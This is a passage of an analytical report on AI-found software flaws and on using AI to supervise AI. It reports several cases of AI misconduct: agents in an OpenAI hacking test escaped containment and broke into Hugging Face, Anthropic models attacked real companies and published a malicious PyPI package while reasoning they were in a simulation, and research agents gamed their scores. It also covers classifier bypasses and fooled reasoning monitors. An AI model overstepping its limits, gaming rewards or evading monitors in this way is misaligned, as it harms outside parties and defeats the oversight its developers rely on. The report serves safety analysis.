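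There is no sign that the extra disclosures caused more attacks, or yet that they prevented any. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Six months is too short to tell, because the thirteen firms have only about four zero-days a month between them, and before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the ones they used by September. The counts are too small to reveal a moderate change in either direction, but they do rule out a doubling of attacks. The number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code did rise with disclosures, by about two-thirds compared with the 26 other firms.

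### Where the outside researchers went

Many vendors pay independent researchers who report flaws, but they did not get access to Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working.

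This suggests that firms without the model got some benefit from it, because skilled people moved to code that the model had not already searched. But the effect is small in absolute terms. Among the 981 researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing code, it comes to about one fewer flaw found there every two years. Part of the decline may have started before the launch.

Other outsiders took their place, and outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall. Most of the increase came from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Reports from the firms' own teams rose faster, from about 4 per firm per month to 32, but account for only about a third of the total increase. Many of the newcomers must have been using publicly available models, so Mythos does not explain the whole rise in disclosures.

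### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose large American organisations whose software much of the world depends on as its partners, while two makers of home routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40% of the Chinese flaws in the comparison. A constant difference between the groups would not bias the result, but the design assumes that their disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found some support for this assumption. There was no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, and the groups did not clearly diverge in the months before access. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules, although his data would not include flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

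The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to Chinese firms, but by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, which are more similar to them. The 40% estimate covers only the first two months, ending in May, because some of the 26 firms may have received Mythos in June. Outsiders have no list of who joined, but Oracle went from about 28 flaws a month before the launch to more than 700 a month over the summer. Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models, so the 120% estimate may partly reflect the effect of those models. When Mosk allows for a separate change in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the effect he attributes to Mythos falls to about 63%.

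Two other limits matter more for judging risk. Mosk counts disclosed flaws, but nobody knows how many flaws remain. A firm that has repaired 60 could have 10 left or nearly 10,000. He also has no data on whether users installed the patches, so he can show that vendors offered more protection but not that anybody's computer became safer.

### VulnCheck's count of the ledger

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at a different set of records, Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry has a *hash*, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows the flaw's severity ratings, but the project's name and the details stay hidden until the agreed period of secrecy ends.

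*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's figures for 2 November. The percentages below are recalculated from the counts.

| Findings | Number | Share of all candidates | Share of valid, unique entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Anthropic claims | 37,966 | 100% | – |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% | – |
| Judged valid and unique | 5,276 | 13.9% | 100% |
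| Reported, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 92.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 0.57% | 4.1% |

The press report puts the 4,866 entries at almost 13% of the valid entries, but they are 92% of the valid entries and 13% of all candidates. It also puts the share of all candidates that were fixed below 0.5%, but the share is slightly above that.

The 0.57% is a poor measure of success because Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate before anyone has checked it, and the outside firms had reviewed only about one in six candidates. A better measure is the 4.1% of valid entries that the ledger marks as fixed. However, "valid" here means only that Garrity had removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which left 5,276 entries. Anthropic had sent many of these to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns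 that those may include false positives.

Anthropic's own total is higher. It had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and believed that maintainers had patched 629 (12.4%). DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) gives both this figure and Garrity's but doesn't explain the difference. The totals probably differ partly because Anthropic counts a repair as soon as a maintainer releases it, even if the maintainer never replied or published an advisory, while the details in the ledger stay hidden until the period of secrecy ends.

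The trend also looks different in the two counts. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the first total, from 22 May, of 1,596 flaws in 281 projects. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number fixed at 97, or 6%. On those figures, repairs have grown more than sixfold since then, while reports have roughly tripled. But VulnCheck had counted 202 fixed entries in the ledger by early September, and only 15 more were added in the next eight weeks, while Anthropic's list of candidates grew by 11,813.

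Timing probably explains some of this apparent stall. More than half of the reports still open in November had entered the ledger since early September, and many had probably not reached the usual 90 days. A count early next year would be a fairer test, unless Anthropic adds thousands more reports before then.

Garrity concluded that the evidence still didn't match the way Anthropic had presented Glasswing at its launch. He pointed out that VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic's researchers, about 0.5% of the year's total, and that attackers had exploited only two of them. The low exploitation count isn't much of a criticism, since attackers exploit only about 1% of all published flaws within a few months, which would be about four out of 442. Glasswing was meant to get flaws repaired before attackers found them, and flaws repaired that way never appear in a list of exploited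 flaws.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's claims. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it. Anthropic can't publish the details of an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, but the hashes will let people check its claims later. Until then, outsiders can see the severity ratings of the reported flaws but can't check them.

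### Moving the bottleneck

Anthropic agrees that the project is limited by people rather than models. On 8 October it said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, had manually reviewed about 6,000, and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Less than four weeks later it had nearly 38,000 candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service in which maintainers ask Anthropic to scan their project and then check the findings themselves. The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random input to open-source programs to find flaws. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything at once, Poireault writes.

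This gets information to maintainers sooner, and they know their own code better than an outside firm does. But it moves the work of checking from six paid companies to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

Curl runs on more than 20 billion phones, cars, servers and other machines. In September 2025, a team of seven handled its security reports. Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that they were getting three or four a week, most of which did not describe real security problems. By May 2026, the reports were much better and far more numerous, and he was spending almost all his days on them. He wrote that a growing list of possible security problems "takes a mental toll".

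In the same month, somebody with access to Mythos used it to scan 178,000 lines of curl for Stenberg. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that only one of the model's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities was real, and it had low severity. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 other bugs, with very few false alarms.

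Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced flaws than earlier tools, and Schneier agrees. In US government tests that Mosk cites, Mythos did much better than its rivals at writing exploits, scoring 57.2 against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but those scores don't establish how much better it is at finding flaws. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, so there may have been little left to find. Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden* reports that curl was then preparing a record number of security fixes for a single release. AI tools had found the flaws, but Mythos had found only one of them.

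In October, curl fixed a significant flaw that Stenberg credited Anthropic with finding, according to DIGIT. On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low, and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding came with code to reproduce it, and many included a suggested patch.

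When Garrity published his analysis four days later, the curl team had looked at 34 of them, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirming six as low severity and leaving nine open. It had rejected 76% of the 25 it had decided, compared with about 6% in the outside firms' reviews. The two rates measure different things. The firms check whether a bug is real, and count bugs that a maintainer already knows about or won't fix, while curl's team checks whether the bug threatens its users, which is what matters for risk.

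Stenberg was not especially indignant. He wrote that his team had asked for the scan and that somebody else with a good model would probably have found and reported the same things anyway. Curl had already changed its rules to cope. Since 26 October it has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where any contributor can help fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, so the team has evidently decided that its time matters more than keeping minor flaws secret. That seems right as long as reporters judge the severity correctly.

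### Why the results look so different

The disagreement between Mosk and Garrity is smaller than it seems, because they counted different things. Vendors usually publish a CVE together with a fix, so most of the flaws in Mosk's data already had a repair when he counted them. Garrity's ledger includes flaws from the moment Anthropic decides to report them, and most have not been repaired yet. If a vendor finds 1,000 flaws and repairs 50, Mosk's data will contain about 50 successes. If Anthropic finds 1,000 flaws in volunteer projects and the maintainers repair 50, Garrity's ledger will contain 50 successes and up to 950 apparent failures.

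The people doing the repairs were different too. A volunteer project can't hire more people for a busy month, while Microsoft and Google have large security teams, decide what to scan, and can move engineers to the work when a scan goes well. Mozilla had similar success, although it wasn't one of the launch partners. Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April 2026, compared with a record of 31 the year before, according to etn.se's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*.

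Mosk's own data are weak evidence that repair capacity decides how much a project gains from the same model. Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 a month between June and September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671. Those of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, rose from about 9 to 13 in the first two months and then fell back to between 9 and 10. The Linux Foundation is only one organisation, however, so the comparison proves little.

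### What this means for total risk

Glasswing has probably reduced risk for the large vendors, which repaired many serious flaws that attackers might otherwise have found. Six months of data contain no sign of extra attacks. The reduction could be small, because nobody has measured how many users installed the repairs or how many flaws remain.

The benefit to volunteer projects is less clear. A flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and as Stenberg pointed out, somebody else may find it soon. But a leaked report would help attackers until the maintainers repair the flaw. In the race model, a team that finds flaws quickly but repairs them slowly gains little, and thousands of open reports suggest that many projects are in that position.

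A large number of minor reports can reduce the number of serious flaws that a team repairs. Suppose a project gets 20 reports a week, four of them serious, and has time to deal with 15. If it picks them at random, it repairs an average of three serious flaws a week. Now suppose a scanner adds another 20 reports a week, all of them about real but minor bugs. The team still deals with 15, but now only one report in ten is serious, so it repairs an average of 1.5 serious flaws a week.

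Sorting reports by severity prevents this, and AI could save maintainers time by doing the sorting. Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low severity, so the team could safely have dealt with anything urgent first. Anthropic says it already considers how busy maintainers are when it contacts them. It could go further by sending each project only as many findings as its maintainers say they can handle, starting with the most severe, and including with each a patch that has passed the project's own tests.

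The other remedy is to fund repairs. At the launch, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Some projects could use the credits to write and test patches, but somebody still has to review each patch and take responsibility for it afterwards. If patches are piling up at that stage, paying more reviewers would probably reduce risk more than paying for another round of scans.

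## Using AI to test and supervise other AI systems

AI companies have an even greater shortage of reviewers than open-source projects do. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs that the models had broken into other people's computers. A person would need more than 900 years to read them all at one transcript a minute without stopping. So Anthropic used software to select 9.2 million transcripts with signs of an internet connection and had Claude review them.

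Companies also use AI to supervise AI in more routine ways. Safeguard classifiers screen requests and answers, automated auditors test a model for bad behaviour before its release, and automated researchers look for training methods that correct that behaviour. Each tool resembles the model it supervises, so both may have the same faults.

### How safeguard classifiers work

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). The developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content a model may and may not provide. They use it to generate many artificial requests and answers to train the classifiers. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer while the model is writing it, and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

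This first system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests. It was also vulnerable because neither classifier read the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers could exploit this by getting a model to answer in a private code that looked harmless without the question.

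They therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer along with the question. It needed 50% more computation than the older pair, so they first screened exchanges with a *linear probe*, which needs much less. As a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for every word or piece of a word. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its scores over neighbouring words so that one odd word can't trigger it.

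If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Anthropic compares this to passing a request up to a manager. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed up about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

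Paid testers tried to defeat each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious flaw" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight such questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious flaws found | Real requests refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
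| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Exchange classifier behind a smaller one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The new system would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model if the older pair still added 23%. The improvement in security is less certain than this saving. At the older pair's rate, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. A rate per attempt also makes the system sound safer than it is against a patient attacker, since the one successful tester needed only 30 hours. But nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a single trick that gets detailed answers to all eight questions.

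### The price of caution

The refusal rate depends heavily on how cautious the developer wants to be. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a press report on the launch, quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, but the setting is clearly much more restrictive.

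Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, which led to the American export restrictions that month. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. That rate is for one known technique, so we can't use it to predict how well the classifier will block the next one. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, in which case the bypass probably gave attackers very little.

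The launch settings for biology were even stricter and blocked almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. A mistaken block does little harm to a student, for whom the weaker model's answer is usually good enough, but it does more harm to a vaccine researcher.

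Anthropic sorts computer security requests into four groups. It always blocks help with things like ransomware, which have little defensive use. It also blocks help with writing exploits, although security professionals write them every day, because the classifier can't verify who is asking. It allows some low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, and tries not to block routine defence, such as installing patches.

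In July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company therefore used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. Such an exemption is most useful if a company has it before an attack, so that it doesn't have to apply during one.

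### Tests before release

Petri, an automated auditor that anyone can download, tests how a model behaves. One model invents a scenario, plays the user and supplies fake tool results, while the model under test responds. Another model then scores the conversation. Anthropic has also built a system that searches for categories of question that reliably bring out unwanted behaviour. These categories are more useful to a developer than a single strange prompt.

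These tools can try far more situations than human testers could, but someone still has to think of the right kind of situation. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the worst behaviour its models showed in 2026, which was discovered because of a different kind of test.

Developers also test what a model is capable of. They usually switch off its safeguards first, because they can't measure how well a model hacks, for example, if it refuses to try. The results show how strong the safeguards need to be. This is a sensible protective use as long as the test stays contained.

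### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym. Its agents worked on machines with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory.

OpenAI traced the trouble back to May, during training, when agents that couldn't finish their tasks began leaving notes for each other on this server, asking for missing files. By the end of the month some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the hacking test. The staff on call investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the server crashed, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

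Within days, agents had escaped through another unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and they found passwords and other credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's account that the company had failed to act on several warning signs.

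The test was badly designed as well as badly contained. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the stored original, copied it and received a reward.

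The damage to Hugging Face, which had no part in the experiment, counts as tool harm under the net-harm test. Nobody has shown whether what OpenAI learned justified that damage. But the experiment was almost certainly not risk-minimising, because OpenAI could have learned nearly the same thing more safely, for instance by copying the necessary packages onto sealed machines and leaving out the tasks that no model had solved.

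OpenAI could also have kept some supervision without distorting the measurement. It found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure, but these might also change how well the agents do on the test. A monitor that only watches the boundary, and stops the run when an agent tries to cross it, wouldn't have this problem.

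OpenAI shut down the research model that did most of the damage and removed Artifactory from the research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, with no route to the live internet, even through another service. It is also extending a system in which models review agents' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

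OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though it's easier to detect an attack when you already know what it looked like. But in June an alarm did go off, and people let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitoring.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three cases came from "capture-the-flag" exercises built by the security company Irregular, in which a model has to find a secret on another machine. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding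 between Anthropic and Irregular.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

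In July, Anthropic described these as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It has since changed its mind. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that it shouldn't have relied so much on the models' explanations.

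The July review found six bad runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500. The risk per run is small, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several bad runs at that rate. The easiest remedy in this case would have been to try opening a public web page from the test machine before the exercise started. That check takes almost no effort, so omitting it would be hard to justify under the ALARP rule. Neither company's accident is a good argument against testing itself, since the alternative is to release models without knowing what they can do.

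Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it identified suspicious transcripts. It has since tightened the environments in which it trains and tests models, expanded its monitoring, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without hacking safeguards. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents.

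Anthropic's audits now also include a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it's hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

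### Automating alignment research

*Alignment research* looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend, and several groups have tried to automate parts of it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduces failures such as political bias in models with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described Claude agents that looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

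The largest of these studies came out in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models. (The study is also known as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a title that promises rather more.)

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
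|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Gains advantages it doesn't need, secretly or harmfully |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it has the information to recognise as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
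| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a loophole in the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't have the answer |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

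The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of the other scores 30% (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1), compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The study also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

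Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best-scoring methods also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never been told about. The improvement also appeared in Petri's conversations for nearly all ten failures, and it held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

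Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents, because the agents could learn from every attempt, while the researchers submitted an idea and never found out how it did. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and avoided damaging the model's other abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have been able to fix their idea in an afternoon.

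The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck may have raised it. If all 150 methods really closed 50% of the gap and each measurement had a random error of about 5 points, the luckiest would still score about 63%. The agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, against an average of 20% for six researchers' ideas, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Anthropic seems right that agents can search through many possible methods cheaply and that people can choose the benchmarks and refine what the agents find.

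Anthropic also tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is more capable than Sonnet 5. This closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the score, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

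### When the checker has the same faults

Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of cases. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both miss 10%, and the second check has added nothing. In general, if each check misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

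If two checkers each miss 10% of cases, even a modest correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the share that both miss from 1% to 3.7%. Adding more copies of the same checker won't help much, because all the copies tend to miss the remaining cases.

Anthropic's review tested whether a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the PyPI attack, and the monitor missed it. Mythos 5 had kept writing that the environment was simulated. This mistaken argument led to the attack, and the monitor accepted it too, concluding that no real harm was taking place.

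The August study has a similar weakness, because Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 recognised in its own work. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of it, because the agents tended to describe what they were doing in their reasoning, but it doesn't assume that future models will do the same.

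*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general objection. It argues that even if an AI researcher neither sabotages its work nor fails to find a solution, its research could look convincing and contain serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Much of alignment research involves "fuzzy" tasks with no clear test of success, such as judging whether the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. A developer with false confidence in the research will release a model it could have held back had it known that alignment had failed.

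The August study doesn't refute this, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it does. They chose failures that already had benchmarks, partly because wrong answers are easier to detect when a benchmark exists. The agents have nothing to work on if a failure is new, or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for it.

### Making the checks more independent

One reply is to combine checks that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads a model's internal numbers, with separate classifiers, which read the model's text. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. But they trained the probe and the classifiers on similar data, so both could still miss a danger absent from that data.

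Anthropic's review supports the same conclusion. The monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, but Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked it and the two other main incidents. At OpenAI, the alarms in June and July came from ordinary security software that detected unusual network activity. Clever arguments can't mislead such software because it doesn't interpret them.

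People can also audit a random sample of the checker's decisions. If a reviewer examines *n* cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Finding no mistakes in 300 cases therefore rules out an error rate above 1% at that confidence level, but ruling out one above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. Random sampling is unlikely to catch very rare disasters. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including any of them.

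Reviewers can do better by concentrating on cases where different checks disagree. They can also plant known failures among the transcripts and count how many the checker misses. But this tests the checker only on kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. Reviewers also have to recognise a problem when they see it, and in June OpenAI's staff looked at one and let the test continue.

Mathematical proof offers much stronger protection against a convincing mistake, though only for some questions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even an unreliable AI system can write the proof, because a faulty proof won't pass. People then have to trust only the statement that was checked and the checking program, which is short enough for experts to examine. Engineers have used a similar tool to prove that the code of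 seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification.

The difficulty is choosing what to prove. A correct proof that OpenAI's test machines couldn't connect directly to the internet would not have stopped the agents from escaping in July, because they went through the package server. To prove that nothing can get out by any route, someone would have to describe every service the machines can reach and update the description whenever an engineer changes one. The proof would also depend on the hardware working as its makers describe.

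Proofs about a model's own behaviour are much harder. Frontier models are too large for current methods to prove much about them, and nobody has defined honesty mathematically. For now, proofs are better suited to the container than to the model inside it. Even there, a person who understands the system has to check that the statement being proved is the right one. If an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof, the checking program won't detect that the statement omits the package server.

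## Screening for dangerous biological designs and faked media

Anthropic's search for break-ins found seven bad runs among 481 million transcripts. Companies that screen DNA orders and people who look for faked videos also find that nearly everything they check is harmless, so most of the alarms from even a very accurate detector will be false.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Take a million items, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of the dangerous ones will find 9.9 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. In general,

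share of alarms that are real = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

where *p* is the share of items that are dangerous, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. When danger is this rare, improving *s* hardly changes the result. A detector that caught all 10 would still raise 10,000 false alarms, but one that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless items would raise 100. A seller who advertises a "99% accurate" detector has therefore left out the figure that matters most to the people who will handle the alarms.

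The usual remedy is a slower second check on whatever the first one flags. Suppose the second check correctly flags 95% of the dangerous items that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first check | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | 9.4 | 100 |

Now about one alarm in 12 is real, but the average number of dangerous items that get through rises from 0.1 to 0.6. If each second check takes 15 minutes, the reviewers need about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person, and thousands of honest people have to wait. That work and delay are easy to justify if a mistake could start an epidemic, but few websites would accept them to catch misleading jokes.

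As with safeguard classifiers, the second check has to use different information from the first, or it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. The company's software compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, since different DNA can produce the same protein.

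When the software finds a close match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This second check is necessary because many correct matches will be harmless. A laboratory developing a vaccine may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and no analysis of the sequence can establish who will receive it.

Real attacks seem to be extremely rare. James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. If he is right, a supplier could screen orders for years without catching anyone, so the number of criminals caught wouldn't show whether screening works. Staff who have only seen false alarms may also start clearing flagged orders too quickly. Someone therefore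 has to send disguised test orders to check whether the screening catches them.

Screening also costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. Many suppliers follow a protocol written by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, but it is voluntary. Free software might help with the cost. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents an automated system that protects the privacy of orders, and suggests that governments might be more willing to regulate if screening didn't put their companies at a disadvantage.

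### What the Microsoft study tested

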